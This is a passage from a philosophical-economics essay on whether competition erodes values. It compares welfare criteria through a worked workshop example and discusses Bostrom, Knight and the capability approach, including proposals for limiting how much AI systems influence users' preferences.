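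Voters will block projects of this kind. In a market, what he calls a "preference entrepreneur" can go ahead anyway, expecting people to change their minds. His example is Steve Jobs at Apple. He sees entrepreneurs' freedom to act against the majority's present preferences and win its approval later as an advantage of markets.

Competition did the same to the workshop owners. With *w* at 3 they would have voted against losing the craft, but eight years later they approve of having lost it. However, in year 8 they would also oppose a law to restore the craft, and they would be glad of it once *w* had recovered to 3. Approval after the event therefore supports both losing the craft and restoring it.

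The answer also depends on when people are asked. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should affect people only in ways they would endorse at the end of a chosen period, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the period's length. The workshop owners switch from rejection to endorsement in year 5.

The customers who came to like the iPhone could have gone on using their old phones, whereas neither workshop owner could keep the craft alone without losing most of her trade. Von Weizsäcker's test for advertising might also separate the two cases. He regards an advertisement as possibly illegitimate if it keeps someone at a stable point with a lower *V* than she could otherwise have reached, as cigarette advertising may do to a smoker. If *V* is higher for K/K, competition keeps the owners at such a point. But the test is only as reliable as our knowledge of *V*, and no one can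 observe *V* by watching what the owners choose in year 8.

Von Weizsäcker sees the progress of Western societies as a kind of proof that preferences are adaptive, because people who kept regretting changes would have stopped making them. Vanberg replies that von Weizsäcker considers only adaptive and anti-adaptive preferences, and that other theories could also explain why behaviour is fairly predictable.

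The 2013 version of the theory lets a person's preferences depend only on her own past consumption. One part of von Weizsäcker's 2024 book covers how people influence one another, including through imitation and advertising. He still maintains that economists can allow for all this and remain normative individualists.

### Wanting to want the craft

People also have preferences about what they want. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants to be rid of that desire. The economist Amartya Sen proposed in the 1970s that a person might rank outcomes and also rank the possible rankings of those outcomes that she could have. For example, someone who enjoys meat may wish he liked vegetarian food better.

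An economist could ask the workshop owners in year 8 how much they would like to care about the craft. Some would say they miss caring about it and think less of themselves for having stopped. By that standard, conversion has made these owners worse off, although they would still choose R/R given their current preferences. Others would say they are glad they stopped caring.

This criterion can distinguish the craft from the barbers' prejudice even though the payoffs are the same. A barber who had always been ashamed of disliking the minority will welcome losing that dislike, but one who was proud of it won't, at least at first. The distinction therefore depends on what the barbers think of their own attitudes.

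Von Weizsäcker objects that theories of this kind bring back fixed preferences one level higher. They assume that people's rankings of their own preferences stay the same while the preferences themselves change, and it is hard to see why they should. An owner who feels bad about having lost her love of the craft can feel better by deciding that it was sentimental, and a rival who never wished to care about the craft will have an easier time from the start. Conversion and selection can therefore remove the wish to care as well as the attachment itself. One could appeal to what people would like to wish, but competition might change that too.

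Higher-level preferences may still change more slowly. Kanwal and Tran distinguish several layers, from immediate wants and practical goals to a person's sense of who she is and her most general values. They suggest limiting the conflict that an AI system causes between these layers. In one of their examples, a person earns money to support a family, but the growing demands of the job undermine family life. An economist who measured such conflicts in the workshops might find one in year 3, when the owners still think of themselves as craftswomen. By year 8 their idea of themselves may have changed too, leaving no conflict to measure.

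### Corrected preferences

Behavioural economists have shown that people often choose badly by their own standards. Many of them therefore judge welfare by what a person would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. These corrected choices are supposed to reveal the person's true preferences, which ignorance and temptation had hidden.

Such corrections would help an owner who gave up the craft because of a rumour or a moment of weakness. But neither owner in the example has made a mistake. A perfectly informed and self-controlled owner would still choose K/K in year 0 and R/R in year 8, so the economist still has two sets of preferences after correcting them.

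She might also doubt that every person has one true ranking to discover. In 2013 Scott Halpern and colleagues reported an experiment in which seriously ill patients filled in forms about their future care. When comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent of patients chose it, compared with 43 per cent when life-prolonging treatment was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the pre-ticked boxes and invited them to reconsider, but hardly anyone changed their choice. If a tick on a form can affect such a serious decision even after people know about it, there may be no earlier preference for the economist to recover.

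Kanwal and Tran propose a narrower requirement, that an AI system not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences rest. They explicitly exclude moral disagreement. This avoids the need for a complete set of true preferences, but the requirement does not cover the case of the workshops, because an owner can lose her love of the craft without believing anything false.

### Opportunities and choices

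In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the British economist Robert Sugden focuses on people's opportunities instead of asking which outcome they really prefer. He argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they might come to want, and that markets serve this interest by letting them make any exchange that everyone involved is willing to make. A person's opportunities do not shrink merely because her preferences change.

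By this standard, the workshops had a problem from the beginning, because the owners had no means of making a binding agreement and so could not reach K/K together. If they still have none in year 8, they still lack that opportunity, even though neither of them would now use it. Of the criteria considered so far, only this one gives a verdict that does not depend on *w*.

But suppose the town sets up an office in year 8 that will enforce any agreement the owners want. Their opportunities are then complete, no owner asks for an agreement, and an economist who follows Sugden has no further complaint. She can criticise the lack of an agreement, but not the loss of the craft itself. She must also accept that more options are better even for people who would rather have fewer. For example, the owners in year 0 might want an agreement that they could not later cancel.

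Viktor Vanberg, whose term "normative individualism" von Weizsäcker adopted, likewise starts from choice. He distinguishes utility individualism, where the aim is to measure how well an outcome serves people's interests, from choice individualism, where the test is what they would voluntarily agree to with good information. In year 0, choice individualists would accept an agreement to keep the craft, and in year 8 they would accept the owners' decision to leave things alone. As Christoph Vanberg points out, they do not need to know which outcome is truly better, so they need neither a single ranking nor a theory of how preferences change.

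They can, however, ask whether both owners would have agreed, before competition began, to rules under which either could ruin the other by dropping the craft. With *w* at 3, both would have refused if they could have had a binding agreement instead. This gives choice individualists a reason to object to how the craft was lost. The same reason applies equally to the barbers, who would have refused to let competition end their ban.

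Choice individualists also have difficulty defining "voluntarily". Halpern's patients chose freely and knew about the tick on the form, but it still influenced them. Unless choice individualists say which influences make a choice less than voluntary, they have to accept every preference that competition produces.

### The freedom to reconsider

The economist Malte Dold thinks that neither information nor a wide choice is enough. He draws on Sen's distinction between opportunity freedom, which is having valuable options, and process freedom, which is having control over how one chooses among them. For Dold, process freedom includes being able to examine one's own preferences, ask where they came from and revise them. This takes skills such as imagining a different life and weighing it against one's own, which people can lack even when they have many options.

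Dold gives the example of a young academic who could publish a paper in a journal that her friends edit, but who is under too much pressure to stop and ask whether she should. The workshop owners were under similar pressure because they had to keep up with each other, and an owner who took a month off to think about what she was losing would have lost trade. If *w* fell because neither ever had time to think about the craft, the owners lacked process freedom, and their approval in year 8 counts for less. If they thought about it carefully and decided that other things mattered more, an economist who follows Dold has no reason to overrule them.

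This helps to explain why many people trust some changes of mind more than others. But few people examine most of what they value. The owners may have loved the craft in year 0 only because their parents did, and the barbers may have lost their prejudice without thinking about it. An economist who discounted all unexamined preferences would have to discount the original *w* of 3 as well, and she would have no reason to welcome the barbers' change. The criterion also favours people who reflect on their lives over people who are content to live as their neighbours do.

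### How preferences would have developed otherwise

An economist could also compare people's present preferences with the ones they would have had without some influence. Kanwal and Tran use this comparison in a proposal called bounded influence, which would limit how far an AI system may shift its users' preferences. At each date they measure the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a baseline policy. Total influence, the sum of these distances, must stay within a fixed budget. They add a second limit to prevent rapid shifts, but as written it restricts the distance at any one date, not how fast that distance grows.

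One can measure the influence of competition in the same way. The table gives the total gap in *w*, summed from year 0 to year 8, for three baselines. The last column shows which outcome the owners would prefer in year 8 if their preferences had followed the baseline.

| Baseline | *w* in year 8 | Total gap over the period | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement protects the craft | 3.00 | 14.0 | K/K, by 7 to 5 |
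| *w* falls by a tenth each year for other reasons | 1.29 | 5.4 | K/K, by 5.29 to 5 |
| Competition takes its course | 0.50 | 0 | R/R, by 5 to 4.5 |

If competition is the baseline, it has had no influence, and an agreement to protect the craft would be the intrusion, with a total of 14.0. Which of the two counts as an intrusion therefore depends on the baseline one chooses.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline varies with culture and circumstances. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. The barbers are such a case. If the baseline is the barbershops with the ban still in place, competition has exceeded any reasonable limit on influence, and most people would be glad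 it did.

The baseline for a chatbot is fairly easy to imagine, because the same user could have spent the evening without it. Nobody has lived outside economic competition in the same way. An economist who wants to say what the owners would have wanted without competition has to describe another society, with its own pressures on what people value.

### The criteria compared

The table shows how each criterion applies to the workshops and what an economist has to add to people's own preferences in order to use it.

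| Criterion | Result for the workshops | Value judgement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of both profiles | Neither K/K nor R/R is better | Earlier and later preferences each have a veto |
| Von Weizsäcker's improvement sequences | The change to R/R was not an improvement; with partial arrangements, K/K may be better | The end of a series of welcome steps is better than its beginning |
| Preferences about preferences | K/K is better if the owners wish they still cared | These wishes outrank ordinary wants |
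| Corrected preferences | K/K is better in year 0, R/R in year 8 | Some influences on choice are errors, and preferences at a particular date count |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | The owners lack an opportunity until they can make a binding agreement, whatever *w* is | More options are better, even unwanted ones |
| Choice individualism | The owners may keep the craft in year 0 and leave it alone in year 8 | Voluntary, informed agreement is enough, wherever preferences come from |
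| Dold's process freedom | The result depends on whether the owners could reflect as *w* fell | Preferences count for more if people were able to examine them |
| Counterfactual baseline | K/K is better if *w* would have stayed above 1 | One way for preferences to develop is the normal one |

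## Values that no preference records

Suppose the workshop owners satisfy every criterion in year 8. They know the facts, have had time to reflect and do not wish that they still cared about the craft, and the town would enforce an agreement to restore it if they wanted one. They still prefer R/R. Someone who says that the loss of the craft is nonetheless a loss could mean any of three things:

- **Misunderstood good.** The owners would want the craft if they really understood it.
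- **Lost well-being.** The owners' lives go worse without the craft, whatever they want.
- **Lost impersonal value.** A world with the craft in it is better, even if it is better for nobody.

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) contains the best-known version of the claim about misunderstood goods. To find out which of two pleasures is better, Mill would ask people who have experienced both. Knowing the facts is not enough, since a newcomer could read about pottery for a month and still not know what it is like to make a pot. The owners have lived both with and without the craft, and they prefer life without it. Mill's answer to such cases was that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant, easily killed", and soon dies in most young people whose work gives it no exercise. The owners would then have lost the ability to judge. This explanation fits the way *w* fell, but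 it also lets Mill disqualify anyone who comes to disagree with him. One could equally say that the barbers have lost the ability to appreciate an exclusive shop.

The claim about lost well-being could be true even if the owners never changed their minds. Their days might contain less pleasure, or exercising a skill might be part of a good life whether or not they want to exercise it.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore used a thought experiment to argue for impersonal value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined two worlds that no one would ever see, one of great beauty and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Moore later gave up this view, and in *Ethics* (1912) he doubted that anything could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling.

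| Claim | Can a welfarist accept it? | Can the Pareto test register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood good | Yes | Only if the analyst uses the preferences people would have if they understood |
| Lost well-being | Yes | Only if "better off" means something other than getting what one prefers |
| Lost impersonal value | No | Only if somebody happens to prefer the world that has it |

Welfarists can accept the first two claims because welfarism leaves open what makes a person well off. The Pareto test is narrower because economists judge each person's situation by that person's own preferences.

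Anyone who believes in impersonal value will sometimes have to reject a Pareto improvement, as the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 under mild assumptions. The workshops in year 8 illustrate the proof. R/R gives each owner 5, and so does K/K with a grant of 0.5 to each. Suppose an analyst adds up the owners' well-being and then adds 1 for the craft itself. She scores R/R at 10 and K/K with the grant at 11. Now suppose each owner would receive an extra 0.1 under R/R. Both would prefer it, but the analyst scores it at 10.2 and still recommends K/K. If she gave the craft a smaller weight, a smaller gain would produce the same conflict. This may not trouble a believer in impersonal value, who already thinks that something can matter without mattering to anyone.

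### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Dafoe cites Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) as an earlier discussion of value erosion. In this essay, Bostrom disputes the comfortable belief that evolution leads to ever more worthwhile forms of life. He imagines that people can run human minds as software, as in Hanson's later scenario, and reasons as follows:

1. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect them with modules from other minds.
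2. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they are more productive and become more common.
3. A software mind can now hire an arithmetic module instead of doing its own sums, a language module to phrase its thoughts, and eventually an executive module to manage its life.
4. Some minds prefer to do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so over time their competitors displace them.
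5. There is no guarantee that the most efficient arrangement of modules resembles a human mind or has any conscious experience.
6. In the extreme case, the economy is rich and technologically advanced, but contains nobody whose welfare matters.

For Bostrom, the catastrophe would be that nobody was left to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological bodies, because he thinks a conscious mind on a silicon chip would matter just as much.

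An economist who examined these steps one at a time might not object to any of them. A mind that hires a module gets something it prefers, and the hobbyists lose out through selection, which can happen in an efficient market. It is also hard to say which purchase turns a mind into a mere collection of services.

If competition eventually leaves nobody who could be better off, every outcome is Pareto efficient, including one in which all the factories burn down.

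The tests for changing populations can detect a little more. The P-test counts potential people, so it classifies the uninhabited future as inefficient if those people would be glad to exist and nobody else would lose. The A-test counts only the people who live before the society empties, so it detects no loss if they do not care what comes after them.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on impersonal value. A welfarist who adds up well-being can say that a world without any well-being is worse than a world full of happy people, but one who thinks an outcome can be bad only by being bad for someone would have to disagree.

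All these judgements depend on which agents count. In Perrier's version of the Pareto test, an institution gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1, and only agents with a weight above 0 are compared. Suppose the institution gave Bostrom's modules a positive weight because they make choices and pursue goals. The analyst would then check whether the modules were getting what they preferred, and might certify a world without conscious experience as efficient and prosperous. Perrier takes no position on which AI systems have welfare. His theorem requires only that the weights be fixed or follow a rule that gives the same answer in every relevant context, and such a rule could still be wrong about who is conscious.

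In Bostrom's other scenario, workers remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport for their own sake. We evolved these tastes because they were once useful, but in future the fittest workers might do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Selection could also favour workers who wanted such a life, in which case the outcome would pass the Pareto test. If they were also happy, anyone who thought their lives impoverished would need a standard other than happiness.

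Bostrom presents both scenarios only as possibilities. Consciousness might be necessary for high intelligence. Art and wit might survive as hard-to-fake displays of ability, though software minds might show their ability more efficiently by letting a trusted inspector examine them.

He calls agents "eudaemonic" if they spend some of their resources on the things that make life worthwhile. If such agents were at a competitive disadvantage, he thinks the only remedy might be a worldwide policy that changed what helps agents survive, for example by taxing their rivals. A country that tried this alone would fall behind the others. Whoever ran the policy would have to decide which activities make life worthwhile, so the remedy requires the kind of standard that economists try to avoid.

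### Knight on wants and character

The American economist Frank Knight argued in *The Ethics of Competition* (1923; Spanish translation *La ética de la competencia*, 2002) that nobody can say how efficient an economy is without first deciding what counts as useful. He illustrated the point with machines. Matter and energy are conserved, so whatever goes into a machine comes out in some form, and in purely mechanical terms every machine is 100 per cent efficient. We call an electric motor wasteful because we want motion from it and have no use for the heat.

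Economists usually measure the satisfaction of wants. Knight agreed that competition tends to move resources to where they add most to the market value of output. But he denied that this was an ethical ideal, because the economy also produces the wants. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) had already cited J. M. Clark's observation that one department of a business may supply the desires that its other departments satisfy.

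In the later essay, Knight described market valuation as a vicious circle. Prices depend on demand, and demand depends on people's tastes, their incomes and the available substitutes, all of which the economic system influences. A bottle of old wine may cost as much as a barrel of flour, but he thought nobody would claim that the two had equal ethical value. He therefore wanted to judge an economy mainly by the wants it creates and the character it forms.

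Knight wrote that anyone who condemned the creation of wants in general would have to reject most of education and civilisation. Hayek said much the same to Galbraith nearly four decades later. But Knight suspected that business usually changes wants for the worse. Firms care more about changing what people want than about the kind of change, so they presumably make whichever changes are easiest and cheapest, and he thought it easier to corrupt people than to improve them. This is a reason to be suspicious of commercial influence, but not evidence that its overall effect is bad. Enke's evidence from folk tales suggests that trade improved some values.

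Knight was equally worried about the competitive motive. He compared business to a game in which people seek profits as they would trophies. Everyone has to play and is judged by their success, even people who would much rather do something else. He complained that Americans recognised two virtues, winning and, to a lesser degree, losing gracefully.

He granted that competition gets things done, but asked what things. He considered it by three older standards:

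- By the standard of happiness, rivalry can make work more interesting for those with a chance of winning. For the rest, Knight thought it more likely to be a whip. He believed that happiness depends more on affection for others than on material goods.
- The Greek philosophers valued perfection in what people do, and merely beating a rival does not amount to that.
- Christianity judges people by their motives and praises humility, which Knight considered the opposite of the competitive spirit.

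Knight also rejected survival as an ethical standard. He attributed that standard to Herbert Spencer and the utilitarians. The conditions of survival are biological laws, and following them may be prudent for someone who wants to live. But he thought ethics was about choosing between ways of life. Bostrom's argument relies on the same distinction, since the most efficient modules are the fittest, but that does not make them worth having.

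Knight took his ideals from the common sense of modern Christendom, which he thought uniform enough in a given country and period to serve as a standard. But he also wrote that the economic system tends to shape people's minds so that they will justify it. If so, a few generations of commerce could change the common sense he relied on, and his standard would stretch like von Weizsäcker's rod. Anyone who wants a standard that can detect this change has to defend it with reasons, not by appeal to general agreement.

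Knight did not propose to abolish competition. He thought that its radical critics greatly underestimated how much worse the alternatives could be.

### Happiness, lists and capabilities

Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well, following an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Well-being is getting what one wants in the first kind, happiness in the second, and having certain good things, whether or not one wants them, in the third.

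A happiness standard needs little theory of the good life, since nearly everyone agrees that it is good to be happy. An economist could use it to compare the workshop owners in year 8 with the owners in year 0. But people can become content with less. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen reported on a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among the men, 48.5 per cent described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the women. Sen thought the women reported less illness because they had learned to expect and complain of little, not because they were much healthier. Answers about happiness may adapt in the same way. Even if people report their feelings accurately, the feelings themselves adapt, so the owners may be just as cheerful without the craft.

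A list of goods avoids this problem. Parfit suggested that such a list might include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. Bad things might include being manipulated and enjoying sadistic pleasure. The craft develops its owners' abilities. Few people would list a barber's enjoyment of turning people away as a good, and his case is not far from sadism. The list can therefore distinguish the craft from the ban although their numbers are the same. It can do so even if the barber is proud of his prejudice, while his preferences about his own preferences would not help in that case.

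Sen's own proposal was to look at capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only one of them could have a meal. Sen leaves the choice of important capabilities to public discussion. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a list of ten in *Women and Human Development* (2000):

- life
- bodily health
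- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

She argues that a just society would bring everyone up to a minimum level of each.

Capabilities differ from the opportunities that Sugden wants to protect because they include only options that people have reason to value. Competition deprived both workshop owners of the capability to work at their craft, whether or not they still wanted to. It is less clear whether that loss matters, because Nussbaum's capabilities are broad, and an owner with a decent income, friends and time to play might reach the minimum for all ten without practising a craft. The case that it matters would be stronger if competition were eliminating every kind of skilled work.

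*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* builds on the capability approach. It defines the value of a policy, firm or technology as what it adds to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The analyst must also consider how the benefits are distributed and whether they stay within environmental limits. Prices and profits are useful but incomplete signals of this value. At critical thresholds, a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a loss in another, so even a very large income would not compensate for losing all friendship.

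The paper applies this to jobs that AI systems take over. If a machine replaces a potter, a government could make up her lost wages. But her job may also have given her a daily routine, companions, skills and a standing in the town, and the paper argues that an analyst should ask what will replace each of these. Losing them is more like losing the craft than losing income is. By the paper's definition, Bostrom's uninhabited society would create no value for people, however much it produced, because it would have no people whose capabilities could grow.

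*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* deliberately gives no formula. Before using the theory, an analyst must decide whose flourishing counts, which dimensions to include, what the baseline is, how far ahead to look, how to treat distribution and uncertainty, and who may legitimately make these decisions. The paper starts by counting the flourishing of human beings and the planet, and says that credible evidence of sentience in AI systems would require a revision. Two analysts who accept the whole theory could still disagree about the workshops if they chose different baselines.

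### Paternalism, disagreement and moral progress

Normative individualists think all these standards let the analyst bring her own tastes back in. An official with a list of goods might order the owners to resume the craft for their own benefit, although both would rather not.

The standard alone does not imply such an order. One can think a friend has wasted her talent and still leave her alone. Nussbaum also replies that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them, so that someone with enough food remains free to fast. This reply works well for things like literacy, which one person can have while another declines it, but less well for the craft, which one owner can afford to keep only if something stops the other from dropping it.

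Bostrom's remedy raises a much greater danger, because the authority that judged which lives were worthwhile would have power over the whole world. Dafoe warns that advanced AI could make totalitarian rule robust enough to lock in bad values. If a global authority judged wrongly, people might have no way to correct the mistake.

However, deferring to people's preferences still allows some outside influence. If an economist refuses to examine what shaped those preferences, the judgement is partly determined by whoever manipulated them, as Perrier points out, or by impersonal competition.

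People also disagree about what belongs on a list. Knight's Christian ideal of humility conflicts with his Greek ideal of excellence, and someone who is happily childless may object to Parfit's inclusion of parenthood. Sen proposes acting where the reasonable standards agree and accepting that they will leave some questions open. The standards agree closely about Bostrom's uninhabited society, which has no happiness, knowledge, friendship or capabilities. They disagree much more about the workshops or Alexander's Las Vegas, where people are content and have other good things. The standards are therefore most useful in the extreme cases, where preferences provide the least information.

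The most serious worry is that a standard may preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. Nussbaum draws on Aristotle, who believed that some people were slaves by nature and that paid manual trades degraded the mind. Someone who adopted his views as a permanent standard would have recorded the abolition of slavery as a decline, and might have welcomed the disappearance of craft workshops.

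Defenders of such standards can reply that the standards are open to revision when people find good reasons. Opponents of slavery, for example, could explain what Aristotle had got wrong about the people he considered natural slaves. Competition changes values without giving people such reasons, but that does not make the change bad. The barbers were right to lose their prejudice, even though they lost it because of competition. To know whether a change was progress or decline, one has to examine the old and new values themselves.

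### Can one allege erosion without such a standard?

Someone who claims that people sacrificed something doesn't need an outside standard, because the people in the trap still want what they gave up. For the other losses, she might try several ways of avoiding such a standard.

If she relied on people's earlier preferences, she would have to explain why those should prevail for the craft but not for the barbers' ban, since earlier and later selves seem to have equal standing. The obvious explanation is that the craft was worth keeping and the ban was not, but that judgement relies on an outside standard.

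She could object to the process, since competition changed the owners' minds without giving them any reasons. That would justify discounting their approval, but it would not show that they had lost anything.

She could also state her complaint as her own preference about the future. But then she could tell later generations only that she would have liked them to live differently, not that they were missing something.

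A more cautious argument is that competition may permanently destroy something before anybody knows whether it mattered, so it might be wise to keep a few craft workshops going. The argument requires only some chance that the craft is valuable. But nobody can preserve everything, and few people would keep a few segregated barbershops open in case the old prejudice turned out to be right. Even someone who is unsure what is valuable has to judge which losses are worth worrying about.

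An economist who says nothing has been lost, because everyone in year 8 is content, also relies on a view about what is good. He assumes that only the satisfaction of present preferences matters, and he cannot defend that assumption by pointing to the owners' satisfaction.
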